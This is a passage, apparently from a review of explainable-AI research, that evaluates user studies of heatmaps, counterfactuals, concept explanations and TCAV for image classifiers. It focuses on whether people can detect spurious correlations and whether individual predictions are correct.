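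The researchers also linked colour and block shape to the type of animal. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could use colour when the legs did not clearly show the type. Outside this range, colour gradually became random, which made the link hard to see. Block shape was random in the ambiguous range, but animals with clearly inward legs had mostly cubic blocks and those with clearly outward legs had mostly rounded ones. Shape was therefore easier to notice than colour, but it added no information beyond what the legs provided. Background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

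### Measuring what the classifier relies on

A classifier may not use an attribute even if that attribute is linked to the label in the training images. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's scores for pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. The classifier gives each image a single score, whose sign determines the label.

| Attribute changed | How often the label changed | Median change in score | R² |
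|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Rotation (left or right) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score change that a straight line can predict from the change in the attribute. Colour has a high R² because making an animal redder moves the score in a fairly consistent direction. Turning the animal typically moves the score more than changing its blocks does, but in no consistent direction.

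The researchers counted legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture (rotation and bending) as irrelevant. This division is reasonable but not sharp, because bending an animal changes the label almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks. A participant who called posture relevant wasn't entirely wrong.

### Examples, counterfactuals and concepts

Sixt and colleagues argue that an explanation should teach people more than they can learn by looking at images and the classifier's outputs. People often discover real biases this way, as when Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour. The baseline group therefore saw a grid of 50 example images, arranged in five columns by the certainty of the classifier's predictions, from very certain of one animal, through "unsure", to very certain of the other.

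A second group saw a grid of counterfactual images. In each row, a single animal changed step by step as the classifier's score moved from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers produced these rows with an invertible neural network. An ordinary classifier discards information on the way to its output, so nobody can run it backwards to recover the image. An invertible network keeps the information. A function $\varphi$ turns the image $x$ into a list of features $z$, and the inverse function $\varphi^{-1}$ turns a list of features back into an image. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

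$$z = \varphi(x), \qquad f(x) = w^{\top} z + b$$

To change the score, the program moves the features along the weights $w$ and converts the result into an image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^{\top} w$$

Suppose two features have weights 2 and 1, so that $w^{\top}w = 5$. An image with features (3, −1) and $b = 0$ has a score of 5. With $\alpha = -2$, the features become (−1, −3) and the score becomes −5, which reverses the label. The same network classifies the images and generates the counterfactuals, so no separate generator can introduce errors. But the method works only for classifiers that are invertible by design, and this one needed 261 million parameters even for the simple task of telling apart two animals made of blocks.

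A third group saw example images for each of five concepts, with the matching regions highlighted. To find the concepts, a program extracted ten recurring patterns from a middle layer of the network, much as CRAFT does, but with negative numbers allowed. The researchers kept the five that correlated most strongly with the score, though these correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34.

### What the three groups found

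All participants had academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier, with a written reason. Each group started with 80 people. The researchers excluded those whose answers showed little effort or a serious misunderstanding, which left 71 in the baseline group, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

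| Attribute | Correct answer | Example images (baseline) | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Participants scored almost 50 percentage points higher with the baseline than with the concepts (p < 0.001). Guessing would give 50%, and answering "irrelevant" every time would give 40%, so the concepts misled people. About four in five participants who saw the concepts thought the background mattered, and fewer than half thought the legs did. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. It also couldn't separate colour from block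 shape, because both occupy the same place. The weak correlations probably contributed too, since even a perfect reading of these concepts would have explained little of the score. The result is strong evidence against these concepts as presented here, but weaker evidence against concept-based explanations in general.

Counterfactuals and example images did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people identify the legs (p < 0.001) and the colour (p = 0.033), but made them worse at dismissing the background (p = 0.033). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons by attribute, but they corrected the p-values for multiple tests.

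People made mistakes about the background because the counterfactuals changed it slightly. In this group, 21 people mentioned seeing a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A separate network measured the changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Across a row, the background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for the legs, 0.62 for block shape and 0.44 for colour. Block shape changed almost as much as the legs but affects the score far less, so how much an attribute visibly changes is a poor guide to its importance.

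The baseline's high score partly depends on which attributes the researchers chose. A grid of examples shows which attributes correlate with the classifier's labels, whether or not the classifier uses them. Cubic blocks would have appeared mostly on the Peeky side even if the classifier had looked only at legs. The 93% who called shape relevant were right because the classifier happened to use it. The experiment included no attribute that correlated with the labels but that the classifier didn't use. Such an attribute would probably have misled the baseline group, and it would have tested whether counterfactuals can separate correlation from cause.

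### From invented animals to photographs

Sixt and colleagues believe that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably also fail on photographs in which several features are in the same place. This is convincing for highlighting, which can't separate colour from shape in a bird any better than in a Peeky. But concepts can work well on photographs, as CRAFT's did for the wolves in one experiment. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found that concept-based explanations were associated with better performance and ratings in several of the 51 studies with clinicians they reviewed.

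The baseline is less likely to succeed with photographs. Two4Two images vary in ten ways, and participants received a list of five attributes to judge. Photographs vary in far more ways, and without a list, someone studying a classifier for doctors and nurses has to think of hairstyle before checking whether the classifier uses it. Counterfactuals could help by showing a change the user hadn't considered, if a program can produce good ones for photographs.

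### How programs make counterfactual photographs

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the usual goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here the original image has a positive score, $d$ measures how far the new image is from the original, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Without the last condition, the program could produce an adversarial example, an image in which a faint pattern of pixel changes reverses the label but means nothing to a person.

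An image-generating model limits the search to realistic images. Many recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The program adds noise to the photograph, removes it with the diffusion model, and calculates which changes to the photograph would lower the classifier's score on the denoised version. This filters out many meaningless pixel changes.

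The filter doesn't always work. Bender and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiles in photographs of faces, after adding a small copyright tag that tended to accompany one of the labels. They then made counterfactuals and checked them on a second network trained to imitate the first. If a counterfactual shows something the classifier generally relies on, it should usually change the second network's label too. With three existing diffusion methods, only 12%, 15% and 56% of the counterfactuals that changed the first network's label also changed the second's. Without the tag, the figures were 78% to 98%. The methods were less reliable when the classifier had a spurious signal to use, which is when a user most needs the explanation. The researchers' own method scored 100% with the tag, but its search uses another network trained to imitate the classifier, which may give it an advantage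 on this check. They tested usefulness with a simulated user, not with people.

Newer methods give users more control over what changes in the image. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into the diffusion model and let users switch named concepts on and off. This removes the need for a separate classifier that can read noisy images, but users who already have a classifier would have to replace it.

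### Counterfactual X-rays for people without medical training

An older approach trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to explain a classifier that labels chest X-rays as healthy or as showing pneumonia. One generator, $G$, turns healthy lungs into diseased ones, and another, $F$, does the reverse. No dataset contains the same X-ray with and without pneumonia, so training requires $F(G(x))$ to be close to the original $x$, which discourages unnecessary changes.

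These rules take no account of the classifier. The researchers therefore added a penalty for images that don't get the opposite label:

$$\lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1)\rVert^2 + \lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0)\rVert^2$$

where $y$ is a diseased X-ray and $C$ gives the probabilities of "healthy" and "pneumonia". If $G$ produces an image with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the first term is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The penalty raised the share of images that changed the classifier's label from 38% to 95%. Because it pushes the classifier towards certainty, the changes are strong, and the researchers note that experts might find them exaggerated. The method is still in use as a comparison, for example in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026).

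The user study analysed data from 118 people, nearly all without experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays with one kind of explanation: a counterfactual, a LIME map or an LRP heatmap. They could use a slider to blend the original X-ray into the explanation. The classifier was right on half of the images. Participants predicted its diagnosis for each image and, at the end, described in writing what they thought it based its diagnoses on. These two tasks measured performance. Participants also rated their satisfaction, trust, emotions, confidence in their predictions and confidence in their ability to detect pneumonia in future.

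People shown counterfactuals predicted the classifier's output much better than people shown either kind of heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. But they could see the explanation while predicting, so the gain may have come from explanations that gave away the answer. For example, if a counterfactual makes the lungs clearer, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia.

The written descriptions are better evidence. Annotators gave points for naming cloudiness or clarity, and the counterfactual group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People shown heatmaps often named organs or regions instead. The scoring assumes that the classifier relies on cloudiness, because the dataset defines its disease class by cloudiness. The counterfactuals support this assumption, since clouding or clearing the lungs usually changed the label. But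 nobody varied cloudiness alone, the way the Two4Two researchers could vary colour.

The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with its explanations than either heatmap group, and trusted the system more than the LRP group did. Its trust was not significantly higher than the LIME group's, even though the LIME group had predicted the classifier's outputs much less accurately. Every group was given explanations, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped.

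*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, included a group that saw no explanation. The experiment used 131 people and small grey pictures of shoes. It also tested "alterfactuals", which change as much as possible of what the classifier ignores while keeping the label the same. Participants who saw alterfactuals, with or without counterfactuals, predicted the classifier's output better than those who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals alone brought no clear improvement. Leakage may again have contributed to the improvement from alterfactuals, because one that looks like a boot suggests that the classifier chose the label "boot".

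No explanation significantly improved people's judgements of which features of the shoes mattered. The group without explanations already identified the relevant features well. The researchers based the correct answers on their own experience with the classifier and on two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, and acknowledge that these answers may not be completely accurate.

Planting a bias in a classifier removes this uncertainty only if the study also measures what people can find. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a system that writes reports about a classifier's biases. The study trained one classifier with a gender bias and one without, then asked 100 online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. The ratings measure the workers' opinions of the reports, but they don't show whether a reader could predict the classifier's mistakes.

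### Letting users edit the image

In all these experiments, a program chose the changes. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, let 24 people make changes themselves and interviewed them. The participants tried heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for bird photographs, each in one static and three interactive versions. One interactive version had a slider to hide less important information, and another showed the names or locations of bird parts when the user pointed at them. In the third, users could change parts of the bird with six menus, such as turning a red wing blue, and see how the label and the explanation changed.

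Twenty participants found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, but 12 found them overwhelming. Six menus with two options each allow 64 versions of a bird, and 11 participants struggled to separate the effects of different edits. The static concept explanations confused 16 participants, but six of them came to understand the explanations by editing the bird and watching the bars move. Participants generally preferred pointing at parts of the bird to see their names over editing the image.

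These results concern ease of use more than understanding. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand to control their appearance, and didn't report whether participants' conclusions about the model were correct. They warn that users might keep editing until an explanation fits what they already believe.

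In 61 of 72 trials with the menus, people changed one part at a time and reset it before trying the next, much as Sixt and colleagues had done to measure relevance. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend interfaces that allow only one edit at a time, which makes each edit's effect easier to see. But a user who sees only the label can still miss an attribute that matters mainly in borderline cases. For example, changing the colour of a Peeky with clearly inward legs would rarely change its label, so the user might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores colour. Showing the score as well would reduce this risk.

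## Detecting a flaw in a classifier that the user has not been told about

Participants in the Two4Two experiment judged a list of five attributes, so they knew what to check. A developer who has to approve a classifier usually has no such list and may not know whether anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. The case of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow had suggested that explanations expose such faults, but people in several later user studies struggled to find them. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that explanations work mainly when people already know what to look for.

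### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The researchers used classifiers that sort X-rays of hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They added a spurious signal to the training images of only one class, which for the hands was "pre-puberty". The signal was a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, which they count as visible, or a blurred background, which they count as non-visible. They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on the altered images.

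As in the Two4Two experiment, the researchers measured how much each network actually used the signal. Let $s(x)$ be the image $x$ with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that had the signal in training. The spurious score is the probability that adding the signal moves an image from another class into class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(s(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If it labels 180 of them "pre-puberty" after tags are added, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They knew which classifiers had the flaw because they measured the score by adding the signal to images themselves.

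### Three measures of detection

Before testing people, the researchers compared the explanations of spurious classifiers, $f_s$, with those of normal ones, $f_n$. In the formulas, $E_f(x)$ is the explanation of classifier $f$ for image $x$, and $S$ measures how similar two explanations are.

The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) applies when the user knows the signal and chooses images that contain it. It compares the spurious classifier's explanation with an ideal one, $E^*$, that marks only the signal, so a high value is good:

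$$\text{K-SSD} = S\big(E_{f_s}(s(x)),\, E^*\big)$$

The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) applies when the user doesn't know the signal and looks at ordinary images. It compares the explanations of a spurious and a normal classifier for the same image. A high value is bad, because the flawed classifier then looks just like the sound one:

$$\text{CCM} = S\big(E_{f_s}(x),\, E_{f_n}(x)\big)$$

The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two classifiers on an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad here too, because a classifier that ignores the tag gets much the same explanation as one that depends on it:

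$$\text{FAM} = S\big(E_{f_n}(s(x)),\, E_{f_s}(s(x))\big)$$

The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) matters most in practice, because a developer who has never thought of hospital tags won't know to look for tagged images. If one X-ray in a hundred has a tag, someone who looks at 20 heatmaps has only an 18% chance of seeing a tagged image. Heatmaps of untagged images can help only if the flaw changes how they look too.

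### Results for heatmaps

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmap method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
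|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they hardly marked the blur. Heatmaps of normal classifiers also marked the tag, with a similarity to the ideal map of 0.46 to 0.61, although these classifiers made almost no use of tags. A user who sees the tag highlighted in a heatmap therefore can't conclude that the classifier relies on it.

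Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal, but their CCM figures support this less clearly. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal classifiers did differ on ordinary images. The conclusion may still be right, because a heatmap can differ from a normal classifier's without looking wrong. Two normal classifiers would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, so CCM needs the similarity between them as a baseline to show how much of the difference comes from the flaw.

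### How TCAV works

The second type of explanation was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. This is the procedure that Fel describes, which finds the direction $v$ in one layer's activations that separates the user's images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The program then calculates how the score for class $k$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

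$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns them into the class score. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, then $S_k(x)$ is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. This is positive, so more stripes would raise the zebra score for this photograph.

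The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images in class $k$. If stripes raise the score for 90 of 100 zebras, the TCAV score is 0.9. It counts only the sign, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one that dominates the decision. Any set of images also produces some direction, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

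Researchers tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often a random word. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell. TCAV's scores closely matched the results of this check. The researchers then showed heatmaps for some of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against these heatmaps, but no workers were shown TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

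For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test for the planted signals and for six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect. When they tested for a planted signal directly, TCAV revealed a classifier's reliance on the tag or the stripes but not on the blur, and it gave few false alarms. The scores for the six anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal classifiers, so a developer who tested only the anatomy would not have noticed the flaw.

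ACE, which finds concepts automatically, did not solve this problem in the researchers' check. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third type of explanation ranked training images by their influence on the classifier's output for a new image. When the new image was a tagged X-ray, a spurious classifier's list contained more tagged training images, but a user would have to start from a tagged X-ray and notice the pattern. The list can also be falsely reassuring, because with spurious classifiers more of the top-ranked images came from the same class as the new image, which people normally take as a good sign.

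### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, ranked training images or only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk for conditions they reported as statistically significant.

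| Explanation | Not told: normal classifier | Not told: spurious classifier | Told: normal classifier | Told: spurious classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Ranked training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led people who had not been told about the flaw to clearly reject the spurious classifiers. Among people who had been told, only TCAV led to clear rejection, and only when the spurious signal was visible. Because TCAV also requires someone to choose the right concept in advance, the researchers conclude that the methods can confirm a visible signal that someone already suspects but can't be relied on to reveal one that nobody suspects.

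The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Without explanations, uninformed people rated both classifiers 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still rated the normal classifier 4 but rated the spurious one 3. These explanations made people more doubtful about the spurious classifier, though a rating of 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from using it. Informed people with TCAV rated both classifiers lower, but the gap between them was also one point. The warning may have made them more suspicious in general without making them better at spotting the flaw, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

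The ranked training images did worst. Their median was 3 in all four conditions, so people evidently could not use them to tell a sound classifier from a flawed one.

Unlike the wolf experiment, the study included normal classifiers, so general distrust could not be mistaken for detecting the flaw. But a recommendation, like trust, is an indirect measure of detection. The participants also varied in expertise. Only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

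### Dogs in a bamboo forest

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a classifier's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether the company should sell that classifier. Some of the classifiers were sound, while others relied on the background, had learned from wrong labels, had random weights in the top layer, or had to label breeds that were not in their training data.

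The median ratings for the sound classifier were 4 with gradient heatmaps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the classifier that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues stress this uncertainty, but most people rated the flawed classifier poorly with two of the three methods. The study had no group that saw no heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

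In a separate check without participants, the researchers confirmed that the heatmaps contained evidence of the flaw. They trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and it classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that had appeared with them. All the heatmap methods they tested gave weight to the background, so people can see the evidence of a flaw without acting on it.

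Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mainly because the labels were wrong. The researchers note that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs themselves. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found the same pattern with a program that simulated a user. The program detected label errors with over 95% accuracy from the classifier's predictions, but only 50–65% from heatmaps. Explanations are most needed for flaws that leave the labels correct on the available images, because users cannot detect those flaws from the labels.

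### A flaw that a program can detect

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of the 2022 result. They argue that explanations often contain information about an unknown signal, and they measure this information by training a second classifier to recognise flawed models from their explanations.

For each signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was then tested on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the scores for the two collections of shapes.

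| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The heatmap scores for the 3D shapes stayed at 0.98 or higher even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes that never had it in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

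They also show that the earlier measures can be misleading. In a test with artificial heatmaps, the CCM was 0.991 for an ideal set and 0.996 for pure noise. The second classifier separated the two clearly, with scores of 0.82 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so SSIM evidently depends heavily on the kind of picture and how researchers calculate it.

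The two findings are compatible because they concern different observers. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled as flawed or not. A developer has one model and no label, and can't see a faint statistical difference between heatmaps by eye. Each experiment also used the same signal for training and testing, whereas a developer wouldn't know which signal to look for. A detector trained on models that rely on a stripe might miss one that relies on a hospital tag. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain evidence of the flaw, but a practical tool would have to recognise signals it was not trained on.

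### Newer work on hidden signals

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier whose flaw people could see in heatmaps of ordinary images. The training images of cars had a small white marker in the top left corner. On test images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient heatmap. A person might well wonder why an empty corner matters. However, the textbook warns that such tools work only if the user knows to check, and it reports no test with people. The marker is also an easy case because its position is fixed. If a classifier relied on a blurred background instead, there would be no empty corner for the heatmap to highlight.

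Other recent methods are designed to find the signal for the user. *DEXTER* generates images and text that describe what activates a classifier. For the class "dog sled", it illustrated a ResNet-50's five most active features, all of which an existing catalogue lists as spurious. In one of its user studies, 100 people judged how well such images matched the classifier's attention, which is a different task from discovering a flaw.

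*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) retrains the classifier using counterfactual images and feedback from a teacher. The method outperformed alternatives on five datasets without advance knowledge of the spurious signal, but this result measures the repaired classifiers, not how well people notice flaws. Much of the other work also concerns repair, including *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), which compares correction methods when data are scarce and the spurious signal is strong. The blinded comparison of 2022 still seems to be the most direct test of whether people can discover a flaw they haven't been warned about.

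### What developers do with heatmaps

Professionals describe the same difficulty. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five developers who use heatmaps at work, on tasks such as detecting fake receipts. All five had used heatmaps to spot classifiers relying on the wrong part of an image, and they valued the method. But they had to choose which images to inspect, and one usually looked only at images the classifier had got wrong. A developer who does this would miss a spurious signal that produces correct labels. Another, whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes, could consider only a few major ones.

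The developers also had trouble deciding whether a strange heatmap revealed a real pattern or just noise. They often relied on a "gut feeling", and one compared showing good and bad heatmaps to cherry picking. Sun and colleagues recruited only people who already used heatmaps, so we can't infer from the interviews how common the practice is. Even these supporters found it laborious and uncertain.

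To reduce the searching, Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, a tool that runs an object detector on the highlighted regions and lists what it finds. A developer checking a gender classifier might see "person", "tie" and "bicycle", and mark the last two as irrelevant. The tool then retrains the classifier to rely on the right regions. Twelve experienced engineers used it over two days, and all of them produced a more accurate classifier than existing techniques did. The list helps developers who don't know what to look for, but the detector recognises only 80 types of everyday object, which don't include hospital tags or blurs.

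Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a broader set of tools for examining a bird classifier. The tools combined heatmaps with text explanations, summaries over many images and a way to ask what the classifier would do if a concept were absent. Two thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. Some settled on the wrong bug because they read the explanations as confirming what they already believed. The study had no group without explanations, so the success rate doesn't show how much the tools helped.

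Perhaps most practitioners do not use such tools at all. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they decide whether a vision model is ready for use. The practitioners overlooked some types of failure and generally did not use the methods researchers had developed to find them.

### Heatmaps that contain the answer

If people miss flaws because real heatmaps are poor, they should do much better with heatmaps designed to give the answer away. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, with 43 people who had some experience of machine learning. They compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from images of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses or trains, and participants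 had to discover this from 32 examples. They then judged which classifier was better for particular purposes and images. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring a large part of an image would change the correctly trained classifier's label.

One group saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, Grad-CAM heatmaps or an artificial "oracle", either with the examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. The oracle followed simple rules. In the first task, when the classifier reported a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if there was one. When the classifier reported neither, the oracle highlighted some other object. The difference between the oracle's maps for the two classifiers always indicated the correct answer.

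| Explanation | When participants saw it | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

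No explanation changed accuracy significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point gain. The oracle result is still informative, because anyone who had worked out the oracle's rule in the first task could have answered every question about individual images correctly. Leakage raises scores only if people can decode it, and most of these participants evidently couldn't. The study covered wrong labels, and Im and colleagues leave spurious signals to future work.

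In their written descriptions, 41.7% of participants with the oracle mentioned how the classifiers responded to cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations and 12.5% of those with real heatmaps. In the blurring task, 83.3% of people without explanations noticed that images labelled as having no bus or train kept that label after blurring, compared with 12.5% of those with real heatmaps and 33.3% of those with the oracle. The groups are tiny, but this gap is large, and heatmaps may have distracted people from a pattern that was plain in the labels. Participants who had heatmaps during the test mostly described reading each one separately, while those who had them only with the examples more often described comparing the new image with similar ones they had studied.

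## Telling correct from incorrect predictions by their explanations

Unlike developers, who judge a whole classifier, most users only need to know whether a particular prediction is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help with that. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 50 people. The studies covered Grad-CAM heatmaps and three classifiers designed to be interpretable: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. (This Kim is not the one who introduced TCAV.)

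### Classifiers that are interpretable by design

If a classifier is interpretable by design, its explanation consists of steps it carries out to reach its label, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap only approximates the steps a classifier takes.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by changing a ResNet-50 so that it processes small patches of the image separately, for example 33 by 33 pixels. If $h(x_p)$ is the list of features for patch $p$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, the class score is the average over all $P$ patches:

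$$y^c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^{\top} h(x_p)$$

A heatmap of the patch values therefore accounts for the score exactly. But BagNet ignores how the parts fit together, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Its top five labels still included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. The highest-scoring patches also show that BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph.

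ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, compares parts of the image with stored prototypes. For CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, it learns ten prototypes per species. Each prototype $p_j$ is a list of feature values. During training, the program replaces it with the values of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so the user can look at that patch. For a new photograph, the network computes a list of values $z$ at each position of a 7 by 7 grid and scores the closest match:

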